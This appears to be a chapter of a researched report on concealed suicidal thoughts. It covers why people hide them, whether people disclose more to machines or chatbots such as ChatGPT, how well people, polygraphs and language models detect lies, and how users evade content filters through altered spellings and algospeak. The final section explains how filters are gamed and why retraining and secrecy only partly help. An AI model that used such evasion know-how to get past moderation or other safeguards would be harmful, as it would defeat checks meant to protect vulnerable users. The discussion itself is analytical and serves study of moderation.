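| Suicidal ideation | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| Concern about conflict with a spouse or family | 5.4% | 8.6% |

At face value, the routine screening identified only about a quarter of the soldiers who had suicidal thoughts. But the soldiers who took the anonymous survey were volunteers and may have had more problems than the rest. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* that Warner's team compared the averages of two overlapping groups rather than each soldier's two sets of answers.

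A rough calculation suggests this can't explain the whole gap. In the anonymous survey, 4.7% of 1,712 soldiers, or about 80, reported suicidal thoughts. Even if none of the other 1,790 soldiers in the brigade had suicidal thoughts, the overall rate would be 2.3%, nearly twice the rate in the routine screening. Unless a fair number of soldiers exaggerated when answering anonymously, many must have concealed suicidal thoughts on the official form.

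Stigma was probably only part of the reason soldiers underreported symptoms on the routine screening. A former Army psychiatrist told Psychiatric News that many soldiers thought a positive result would delay their return home, although that was never official policy. In the anonymous survey, only 20.3% of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable answering the routine screening honestly. The percentages in the table suggest that about two-thirds of these cases went unreported, so some soldiers may have been comfortable with the questions but still given the answers they thought would get them home soonest.

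The British study *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* provides a cleaner test of anonymity. Researchers alternated two forms among 611 military personnel in Iraq, one asking for a name and contact details and the other asking for neither. Only one person declined, so self-selection could hardly have affected the result. The researchers also promised both groups that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care. Even so, 4.8% of the anonymous group reported probable PTSD, against 1.7% of the identified group. These were only 15 and 5 people, and the survey did not ask about suicide, but the results suggest that asking for a name can discourage disclosure even when no official consequence follows.

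Giving their names also affected what people said about stigma. In the anonymous group, 47% agreed that others would see them as weak if they had a mental health problem, compared with 34% of those who gave their names. But about 41% of each group said having a problem would affect their career. People seem to find a practical worry easier to admit than shame, so surveys that collect names may underestimate how often shame keeps people quiet.

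### What makes telling easier

McGillivray and colleagues asked all 513 young Australians what would make them more likely to tell a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts. Two-thirds chose a guarantee of confidentiality. More than half (54%) said it would help if the professional asked, and almost as many wanted to know that the thoughts were treatable or that they would not be judged. People might not act as they predicted, but asking takes little effort, and about a third of those who had not told said one reason was that they had not been asked.

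A good relationship with the therapist may also help people tell. Those who had told their therapist about suicidal thoughts rated the relationship 9 points higher on average than those who had not, on a scale from 19 to 114. Each additional point was associated with 4% higher odds of having told, so a 9-point difference corresponds to roughly 40% higher odds. Telling could also improve the relationship, since someone who gets a kind response will probably feel closer to the therapist.

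Confidentiality is harder to provide because clinicians can't promise to keep everything secret. The clinicians Litschi and colleagues interviewed try to make the limits clear at the first meeting. They explain that suicidal thoughts don't automatically mean hospitalization and that they would break confidentiality only if the danger were imminent. Some also promise to discuss any hospital stay with the client first. When discussing firearms, one clinician tells clients that the aim is safer storage through a bad period and works out an arrangement with them. Nearly all of them accept some measure.

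These clinicians also ask repeatedly and in different ways. Some clients deny suicidal thoughts at intake and mention them three to five sessions later. One clinician estimated that about one in ten military and veteran clients answer no to every question about suicidal thoughts but yes when asked whether they have done anything to prepare for suicide, possibly because they are used to denying the thoughts and less used to being asked about behaviour. Repeating the same question does little to uncover concealment, but a different question or a more trusted listener may help more. This evidence is only the impressions of 17 experienced clinicians, and nobody compared their methods with any others.

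### Do people tell machines more?

In 1973, Greist and colleagues published a computer interview for predicting suicide risk. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reports that people who took the interview preferred it to traditional assessments and answered more honestly. The paper also describes a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, in which people disclosed more personal information on computer forms than by other methods, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour.

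A computer form also removes the interviewer, so these comparisons don't show that the computer itself made the difference. Paper can have a similar effect. In a survey method Turner and colleagues developed, an interviewer asks the questions face to face, but the respondent writes the answers on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will read the sheet later.

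Gratch and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of talking to a machine from the effect of feeling watched. Participants talked to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about topics such as sleep and mood. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a person in another room was watching and choosing its replies. What participants were told did not determine whether a person or a computer actually controlled it.

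Participants who believed a computer was in charge reported less fear of negative judgement (16.5 against 18.6 on the study's scale) and less effort to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Neither score depended on who was actually in charge. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but the figure calculated from its test statistic is about 0.4.

The experiment has two important weaknesses. Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people but analysed only 154, mostly excluding people who did not believe what they were told about who was in control. Removing them after random assignment may have made the two groups less comparable. The paper also measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. However, Lucas and colleagues describe a related publication from the same year in which people revealed more personal details when they thought the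 interviewer was automated.

Lucas and colleagues then tested whether people would disclose more to a similar animated interviewer than on an anonymous form. In their first study, 24 National Guard members back from Afghanistan answered questions about three symptoms of PTSD. They reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymous version and 0.79 to the animated interviewer. But the interviewer worded the questions differently. It asked people to describe any bad dreams, for example, while the forms asked for a yes or no.

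A second study, of 126 service members and veterans, used the same wording for both methods. Participants reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. The gap was clear only among people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.53 to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. Lucas and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more at ease in conversation. They may also have remembered more symptoms in the interview because they had always seen the questions on the form first.

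The evidence conflicts on whether people disclose suicidal thoughts more readily on a screen or to an interviewer. Most people in the app study denied on the telephone what they had reported in the app, but the adolescents in the 14-day phone survey were slightly more open with an interviewer than in an online questionnaire. Those adolescents may have felt they had little left to hide, because the interviewer's research project already had their earlier answers.

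### Confiding in a chatbot

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by late 2024 she had used the word "depression". But she had not told them, her best friend or her therapist that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. Rottenberg had been using it as a therapist called Harry.

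Rottenberg had a human therapist and a close family, so a lack of people to talk to can't explain why she confided in a chatbot. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but Rottenberg might also have told nobody without ChatGPT, and we can't tell from one case which is more likely.

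NPR cites a survey in which 3 in 10 US adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. A psychologist at the American Psychological Association told NPR that chatbots appeal to people because they are free, always available and don't judge, and that many people who are struggling feel they would be a burden on others.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 900 million weekly users that NPR cites, that is about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI called the 0.15% figure an initial estimate that could change materially as its methods improve. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, but did not say how many users gave only implicit signs.

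The 0.15% figure misses users who conceal their suicidal plans or intent. If every explicit indicator were genuine and OpenAI detected them all, the true share of users with suicidal plans or intent would be 0.15% divided by the fraction of them who disclose it. That would be 0.30% if half concealed it and 0.75% if four-fifths did. Nobody can tell from OpenAI's data how many do, so a million disclosures a week doesn't show that people are more open with ChatGPT than with their doctors.

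### The machine, the privacy or the lack of consequences

People might confide in a chatbot because it is a machine, because the conversation seems private, or because they expect nothing to happen afterwards. A chatbot usually offers all three at once. The studies above changed them in different combinations:

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues | Name, medical record and possible referral | The questions | Suicidal ideation: 4.7% anonymously, 1.2% officially |
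| *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* | Name and contact details | Promised confidentiality, no referral | Probable PTSD: 4.8% anonymously, 1.7% with a name |
| Gratch and colleagues | Belief that a person was watching | The animated interviewer | Less fear of judgement when people thought it was automated |
| Lucas and colleagues, second study | A conversation instead of a form | Anonymity and wording | 1.21 symptoms in conversation, 1.05 on the form |

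Privacy and the lack of consequences probably explain most of the openness. In Gratch's experiment, everyone spoke to the same animated interviewer, and people were more guarded when they thought a stranger was watching, even though the stranger had no power over them. In the British study, which involved no machine, people reported less when their name was on the form. The evidence that a machine makes people more open than anonymity alone comes mainly from Lucas's two studies, and question wording, order or chance could explain those results.

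The effects of privacy and consequences are harder to separate. Warner's comparison produced the largest relative difference and is the only one of the four that measured suicidal thoughts, but it changed both privacy and consequences at once. The reasons people give suggest that consequences matter a great deal. Young people who worry about confidentiality and soldiers who worry about their medical records are usually worried about what someone will do with the information. Shame is the main exception, since it can keep people quiet even when telling someone would have no consequences.

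How much people disclose may depend more on how private they think a conversation is than on how private it is. In Gratch's experiment, some participants who thought they were talking to a computer were really talking to a person, and this did not make them more guarded. ChatGPT users may also speak freely without knowing who or what else reads their conversations. They could become more careful if they learned that ChatGPT sends alerts to relatives or the police.

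This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on what people tell a chatbot. Rottenberg may have confided in ChatGPT partly because it would not call her parents or send her to hospital, and for the same reason her disclosures never reached anyone who could have intervened.

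## Can people or machines tell when someone is lying?

People are barely better than chance at telling lies from the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

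The average person correctly identifies 47% of lies (sensitivity) and 61% of true statements (specificity). When they believe a statement, the odds that it is a lie fall by only about 13% ((1 − 0.47) / 0.61 ≈ 0.87). A clinician who finds a denial of suicidal thoughts convincing has therefore learned very little from that impression. Professional experience doesn't seem to help. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 108 studies, police officers, judges and psychologists did no better than students, and confident people were no more accurate than hesitant ones.

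### Why lies are hard to spot

In a 2003 review of 158 possible signs of lying, DePaulo and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters had no link to lying and most of the others had only a weak one. Yet people all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous (Levine, 2018).

People may be poor at detecting lies because they watch for the wrong signs, or because there are few good signs to watch for. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, and the evidence pointed to a shortage of good signs. Training people to watch for the right behaviour can't help much if liars and honest people behave almost identically.

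The judges in Bond and DePaulo's data also judged truths more accurately than lies. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains this with truth-default theory, the idea that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. This habit usually serves them well, because most of what people say is honest. Levine cites surveys in which most people lied rarely and a few people told most of the lies. In his own experiments, judges always believed more than half of the statements.

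If people lean towards belief, their accuracy depends on how many of the statements are true. For a share p of true statements,

accuracy = p × (accuracy on truths) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on lies)

Bond and DePaulo's averages imply that judges are right 54% of the time when half the statements are true, the usual split in experiments, as *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) points out. Accuracy rises to about 60% when nine in ten statements are true and falls to 48% when nine in ten are lies. Suspicious judges catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest people, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

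Some researchers dispute that people believe others by default. In the fourth experiment of *The Source of the Truth Bias*, people seemed to believe statements because they found them internally consistent. Under either account, a listener is likely to believe a denial of suicidal thoughts, since a plain "no" gives them little to be suspicious of and nothing to find inconsistent.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

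A polygraph records physical responses, such as heart rate, while an examiner asks questions. In the widely used comparison question technique, the examiner asks about the matter under investigation and also about general misconduct, such as whether the person has ever betrayed someone's trust. The examiner treats a stronger response to the questions about the investigation than to the general ones as a sign of lying.

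But these responses aren't specific to lying. A truthful person who is afraid of being disbelieved can respond in the same way, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government. Screening is harder than investigating a crime because there is no particular incident to ask about. Examiners ask general questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and honest employees may not be sure of the right answer.

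The Council illustrated the consequences with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. The two columns below show the same test with different thresholds for failing.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
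| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Catching eight of the ten spies means investigating about 200 loyal employees for each spy caught. A less sensitive threshold cuts the false alarms to 39 but lets eight of the ten spies pass. Passing then lowers the odds that someone is a spy by only about 20%, compared with 76% at the more sensitive threshold.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on an area under the curve of 0.90, while the median in the laboratory data that the National Research Council reviewed was 0.86. The Council expected accuracy to be lower in real screening. It also worried that people with a strong motive might learn to alter their responses, so accuracy measured on untrained volunteers may not hold for spies.

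Supporters of the polygraph put its accuracy at 90% or better, according to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and the test correctly classifies 90% of spies and 90% of loyal employees. It would catch 9 of the spies and wrongly flag 999 loyal employees. Because spies are so rare, even a somewhat more accurate test would flag far more loyal employees than spies.

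The Council thought polygraph screening might deter some spies and prompt others to confess, largely because people believe it works. But it advised against relying on the results, and said a failed test should at most trigger a detailed investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500.

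Doctors can tolerate false positives in medical screening if a more accurate test can identify them afterwards, but the polygraph has no such follow-up test.

### Exaggerated symptoms are easier to catch than hidden ones

Psychologists have much better tests for detecting exaggerated symptoms than hidden ones. Someone who fakes an illness has to produce symptoms, which a tester can compare with those of real patients. People who fake often report symptoms that hardly any patient has, or that rarely occur together.

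Memory tests can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a psychologist shows someone 50 pictures, then presents each one beside a new picture and asks which they saw before. A person who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing and score 15 or lower only about 3 times in 1,000. A score that low suggests the person recognised the right answers and avoided them.

People can hide symptoms just by leaving them out, which makes their answers look like a healthy person's. Hiding symptoms is also harder to study than faking them, because healthy volunteers can fake an illness for an experiment but can't hide one they don't have. Courts and insurers have a financial interest in catching false claims of illness, but few institutions lose money when a patient falsely claims to be well.

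Some questionnaires include scales for detecting minimising, or playing down one's problems. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians have used since the 1940s, has an L scale covering small faults nearly everyone has, such as sometimes losing one's temper. A person who denies most of them is probably describing themselves too favourably. The K scale is meant to detect subtler defensiveness.

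These scales measure a general style of answering, so they can't show whether a particular answer is false. The patients in Richards's interviews who feared being sent to hospital had a reason to hide suicidal thoughts but no reason to deny ever losing their temper, so a scale like L could easily have missed them. Such a scale can also flag honest people with unusually strict habits.

### Measuring suicidal associations by reaction time

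In 2010, Matthew Nock and colleagues tried to avoid relying on people's honesty by measuring how fast they sorted words. In the death version of the Implicit Association Test, people use two keys to sort words into categories. Words about oneself share a key with words about death in one round and with words about life in another. Researchers interpret faster sorting in the death round as a sign that the person associates themselves with death.

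*Slower motor speed as a predictor of suicide attempts in high-risk youth* recounts that people with stronger associations of this kind had about six times the odds of attempting suicide in the next six months. The test also added information beyond past attempts and the predictions of patients and clinicians.

Later results are weaker and less consistent. Barnes, Bahraini and colleagues (2016) gave the test to 176 veterans who were psychiatric inpatients. It again predicted suicide attempts over six months, after allowing for other risk factors (odds ratio 1.89 for a fixed increase in score, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 3.12). But veterans who had recently attempted suicide scored about the same as those who had not. In the study of high-risk youth, the test distinguished young people with a past attempt but did not predict later attempts.

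A related test, the Suicide Stroop, measures how much suicide-related words slow people down when they name the colour the words are printed in. *A suicide attentional bias as implicit cognitive marker of suicide vulnerability* (Brüdern, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that most studies did not find the expected effect in people at risk. *Understanding suicidal pathways through the lens of a Dual-System Model of Suicidality* cites a meta-analysis in which the test classified people poorly.

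Even Nock's original result would leave a clinician with many errors. In an invented example, a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% has an odds ratio of six. If 50 of 1,000 patients went on to attempt suicide, the test would flag 30 of them, miss 20, and wrongly flag 190 others. A clinician therefore can't decide what to do about one patient from a sixfold difference in odds alone.

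Implicit tests may also lag behind what people say. In the online study *Suicidality and mood*, changes in people's stated wish to die came before changes in their implicit scores, by about an hour in one analysis and two months in another. If that pattern is general, an implicit test might miss a new crisis that a truthful answer would reveal. The test also needs some cooperation, since the person has to sort the words.

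### Software trained to spot lies

Programs do better than people at classifying written statements, at least on the data that researchers use to test them. The largest review, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), combined results from 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, after adjusting to equal numbers of lies and truths. Trained people scoring statements by hand reach about 70%, so the software's main advantage is that it can process far more text.

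Lie detection has improved surprisingly little in twenty-five years, despite better technology. Language models that researchers trained further on examples of lies beat simple statistical models by 3.5 percentage points. Large language models, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, did 1.2 points worse than the simple models.

The average may also overstate how well the software detects lies. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth could be fully verified. About a quarter used a well-known collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A program can score well on these reviews by learning to recognise the paid workers' writing, without learning anything about lying.

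Accuracy also drops in new settings. Only 24% of the models were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, and those did 4.7 points worse on average. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance, for instance when a model trained on false opinions was tested on false intentions. When either lies or truths made up 90% of the statements, the models averaged 83.6% accuracy, less than the 90% a program would score by always giving the more common answer.

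Lies about one's own mind may be especially difficult to detect. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a statement and to report whether they believed it. A text counted as deceptive if the writer argued against their own belief, even when the statement was true. Models that did well on other datasets performed close to chance on these texts, in both German and English. The language models' explanations suggest that they often treated a text as honest because its claims were factually correct, which may partly explain their poor performance.

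### What language models do when asked for a verdict

In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight language models judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three different instructions. Under the instruction that gave the best results, OpenAI's o3 was right 74.5% of the time and did about equally well on fake and truthful reviews, while GPT-4.1 called 93% of the reviews truthful. Models designed to reason step by step had less of this truth bias on average (59% against 71%), but DeepSeek's reasoning model had more of it than the company's ordinary model.

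A broader test gave much poorer results. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models 700 statements from five datasets: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts and two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game. They told the models to follow one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the runs also supplied passages from the relevant research. Accuracy was about 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them, almost exactly the human average.

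Because 59.4% of the statements were true, a program that answered "truthful" every time would have beaten the models under any of the seven theories. What the theories did change was the models' readiness to disbelieve. Three of them illustrate the range:

| Theory in the instructions | Lies recognised | Truths recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory (most people are honest) | 12.8% | 88.7% | 57.9% |
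| Details and complications (honest accounts contain more of both) | 64.6% | 54.8% | 58.8% |
| Verifiability approach (honest people give details that others can check) | 78.3% | 39.4% | 55.2% |

As with the two polygraph thresholds, a developer who told a chatbot to be more suspicious of denials would catch more false ones but also reject many more honest ones.

Of these datasets, the cheating interviews most resemble a denial of suicidal thoughts, because the students were answering a direct question and had something to hide. On one set, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 74% depending on the theory. Truth-default theory gave the highest accuracy, but 84% of those students were telling the truth, and under that theory the models detected only about one lie in six.

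None of these studies tested the most capable language models of late 2026, which may do better. But larger models did not clearly outperform smaller ones in Velutharambath's study, and if a text contains few signs of lying, that limits how accurately any model can judge it.

### Higher stakes and better interviews

In most experiments, liars face no consequences if they are caught. Frightened liars might be easier to detect, so these experiments may underestimate accuracy outside the laboratory. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research suggesting that signs of lying are stronger in high-stakes, face-to-face conversations. However, Hartwig and Bond report that human accuracy varies little across settings. High stakes also frighten honest people, and a patient who fears being sent to hospital may look nervous while truthfully denying suicidal thoughts.

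Court transcripts offer a partial test, since the speakers had a great deal to lose. Markowitz and Levine cite an earlier study by Miah and colleagues in which language models reached nearly 80% accuracy on such transcripts. In Markowitz and Levine's own study, accuracy on transcripts from the same source was mostly between 56% and 64%. Both results are hard to interpret because the labels marking testimony as honest or deceptive came partly from the verdicts. A model that matches those labels might be detecting lies, or it might only be identifying witnesses the court found unconvincing.

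Changing the questions seems to help more than raising the stakes. Some interviewers try to make lying mentally harder, for example by asking questions a liar is unlikely to have prepared for. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which this approach reached 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews, although Levine and others have disputed the evidence.

In another method, the interviewer asks open questions without revealing the facts they already have, then checks whether the answers contradict those facts. This doesn't require anyone to spot a liar by manner or style. *Lie Detection*, a review of the field, describes support for interviewing in cases with independent evidence as still emerging. It also finds that detection rates in general remain well below the standard of proof in a criminal trial.

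Suicidal thoughts rarely leave that kind of evidence. An interviewer may know about an earlier disclosure or a relative's worries, but both could be out of date by the time the patient denies having such thoughts. An interview designed to trap a patient could also damage the trust that helps people disclose them.

Methods for detecting false opinions look more relevant, because an opinion, like a suicidal thought, is a hidden state. *Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026) describes a technique in which the interviewer asks for someone's view and then asks them to argue the opposite. A liar reveals their real view in the second answer. No clinician or chatbot should try this with suicidal thoughts, since it would mean asking a possibly suicidal person to argue for dying.

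### Can text alone justify overriding a denial?

The table applies three of the accuracy figures above to two invented groups. In the first, a service asks 10,000 users whether they have suicidal thoughts, and 9,900 say no, 100 of them falsely. In the second, staff on a hospital ward hear 300 denials, 100 of them false. The table assumes that the trained software is equally accurate with lies and truths.

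| Who judges the denials | False denials caught, of 100 | Honest users wrongly disbelieved, of 9,800 | Honest patients wrongly disbelieved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average person | 47 | 3,822 | 78 |
| Language models without research passages | 44 | 3,714 | 76 |
| Software trained to detect lies | 74 | 2,509 | 51 |

In the online service, even the trained software would wrongly disbelieve about 34 users for every false denial it caught. On the ward, 59% of the denials it rejected would be false, well above the one third of all denials that are false there, but it would still be wrong about two in five of the patients it disbelieved. In both places, the language models would do little better than picking denials at random.

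Accuracy would probably be lower in real use. The accuracy figures come from reviews, stories and arguments that are usually several sentences long, and a one-word "no" gives the software almost nothing to analyse. The review by Loconte and colleagues also found that 64% of reports examined invented statements, but a person concealing suicidal thoughts may leave them out and say only true things about their day.

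The wording of a denial isn't enough reason to treat it as a yes, especially if the response is to alert someone or send the police. A weak suspicion might justify asking again in different words, because an unnecessary question is only a small burden on an honest user. An explicit contradiction is stronger evidence than wording. If someone describes a plan to die and then says they were joking, the earlier message is a disclosure, and a monitor can take it seriously without working out whether the later one is a lie.

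## What happens when people learn what a content filter looks for?

People who lose a post to a content filter learn something about the rule behind it. They guess which word caused the removal, change it next time, and tell others if the new wording gets through. The filter then misses more posts until the platform eventually notices and extends its rule to the new wording, and people start guessing again.

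Wrong guesses about what a filter looks for can spread as easily as right ones. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao examined over 200,000 movie-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels and described creators changing their captions to get past moderation "as they perceive it", which may not match what the platform does. People may therefore avoid words that no rule forbids.

### Restricted tags on Instagram

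Instagram tried to limit posts promoting eating disorders by blocking searches for some tags and attaching warnings to others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor et al., 2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had replaced the restricted tags with misspellings, which grew more elaborate over time. The communities using these misspellings showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders. Their posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the larger community's posts did, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

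The full title of that summary adds that banning words "makes it worse", which is more than the data can show. The most committed members may simply have been the ones who learned the new tags. Researchers would need to study a similar community that Instagram had not restricted to find out whether the restrictions changed anyone's behaviour. The restrictions may also have kept some casual users from finding the posts, and a study of the people who stayed would miss that benefit.

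Evasion may not be the only reason for the misspellings. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, studied over two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and also found that unusual spellings became more common and more extreme. They point out that distinctive language helps a group build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. A tag that began as a way around a filter could therefore stay in use as a sign of membership, even after the platform dropped the rule.

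The problem now extends beyond spelling. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos whose text, sound and imagery can each look harmless and convey the message only in combination. A cultural event can also give once-innocuous material a new meaning within the group, so a filter can become outdated even if nobody tries to evade it.

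Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to help organisations when someone selects a tag, or suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box. People would have less reason to invent new tags, although the harmful posts would remain easier to find.

### Creators who expect TikTok to misread them

Many people who disguise their words to get past a filter are not posting anything harmful. For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 creators in the US, the UK and Canada who used algospeak, or wording altered to evade automated moderation. Most had received at least one violation notice. TikTok had removed videos, temporarily stopped some creators from uploading and banned a few accounts. The researchers judged all of the posts behind these notices benign. One queer creator, for example, said that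 TikTok always took down their posts that used a reclaimed slur.

The creators chose new wording based on the violations they had received, as the cycle predicts. Some also disguised harmless topics in advance, such as sex education or a fictional murder, because they expected TikTok to flag them wrongly. Seven of the 19 kept inventing new forms, or moved from words to images and gestures, because they thought TikTok could now detect the older ones. Several resented the effort, and one complained of spending more time dodging "this little community guidelines bot" than making helpful videos.

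These interviews can't show how much algospeak is harmless. The researchers found participants by searching for coded terms, but left out videos with graphic nudity, violence or extremism, so they were unlikely to recruit anyone using coded language to spread that material.

One video about suicide awareness used a coded word for suicide. A filter that treated the word as a violation would remove a post that might help someone. The creator presumably used the code because plain language about suicide seemed risky, so stricter enforcement would probably make people use even more coded language in supportive discussions.

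Five creators believed that TikTok had also secretly hidden their videos from viewers, a practice known as shadowbanning. Three others doubted this and thought creators might be blaming the platform for ordinary low view counts. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. The University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), an interview about related research, notes that no statistics on TikTok's moderation are public. In that research, people of all backgrounds censored their own language, but those most afraid of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups.

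### When is it worth changing a post?

Economists and computer scientists study this kind of adaptation as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books, which raises the number without improving the child's prospects.

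Their model is a game with two moves. First, the designer publishes a rule f that gives each set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Then a person with features x can switch to features y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so a rejected person changes their features only if reaching an acceptable set costs less than 2. The designer wants the final decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything.

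Suppose a content filter scores each post and blocks any that scores 10 or more. A user has written a post that scores 12. Removing a point loses the user 1 unit of value, perhaps in time or clarity, and getting the post through gains 3. Scores can be fractions, so the user needs to remove slightly more than 2 points. That loses slightly more than 2 units, which is less than the 3 gained, so the user changes the post.

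If the platform lowers the threshold to 8, the same user would have to pay slightly more than 4, so they give up. But the filter now also flags honest users whose posts score 8 or 9.

More generally, let T be the threshold, k the cost of removing one point, and v the value of getting through. A user whose post starts at score s, at or above the threshold, will change it if

k × (s − T) < v

so anyone who starts below T + v/k can get through. With the original threshold of 10, that means anyone below 13. With a threshold of 8, it means anyone below 11.

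If every harmful post starts at 10 or more and every honest post starts below 10, the platform needs a threshold of 7 to stop all the harmful ones. The table shows what four users would have to do, and each cost is slightly more than the number given.

| Threshold | Harmful post at 12 | Harmful post at 10.5 | Honest post at 9 | Honest post at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Passes after a change costing 2 | Passes after a change costing 0.5 | Passes unchanged | Passes unchanged |
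| 8 | Stays blocked, since a change costs 4 | Passes after a change costing 2.5 | Needs a change costing 1 | Needs a change costing almost nothing |
| 7 | Stays blocked, since a change costs 5 | Stays blocked, since a change costs 3.5 | Needs a change costing 2 | Needs a change costing 1 |

In theory, a threshold of 7 lets the filter make the right decision about everyone, because every honest user finds it worthwhile to change their posts and no harmful user does. But the designer's score in Hardt's model doesn't subtract the effort honest users put into changing their posts, and it assumes they know the rule well enough to do so. An honest user who doesn't know the rule, or refuses to rewrite a harmless post, stays blocked. The TikTok creators are in much the same position as the model's honest users, except that they have to guess the threshold.

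Real filters use many features, and some people can change them more easily than others. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design a nearly optimal rule when the difficulty of changing features has a simple structure, as with the books, where each extra book costs the same whoever buys it. They proved that in general even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is intractable in general. Platforms therefore can't expect to end the cycle by computing a better rule.

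### What secrecy, retraining and costly features can do

The user whose post scored 12 could get it past the filter because the rule was public and stayed the same, and the score was easy to change. A platform can try to alter each of these conditions.

Secrecy works best when people get few chances to see what the filter does, but users of a large platform get many. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a secret rule can leak, and that outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. Hiding the decisions too, as shadowbanning does, slows this down but leaves honest users unable to correct or appeal a mistake. It also encourages the kind of suspicion that the TikTok creators described, whether or not the platform is hiding anything.

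Retraining helps when new wording stays in use long enough for the platform to collect examples of it. Without retraining, detectors go out of date. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a historical dictionary of hateful terms in English, cites earlier research in which classifiers trained on posts from one period became much less accurate on later ones. But retraining requires a steady supply of newly labelled posts, and posts are hardest to label correctly when a word's meaning is still changing or depends on who uses it, as with the reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026).

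More training on difficult examples does not guarantee improvement either. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of one hate speech classifier. Its developers had trained each version on a further round of examples that people wrote to fool it. On Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, the first version scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three later versions scored between 0.55 and 0.59.

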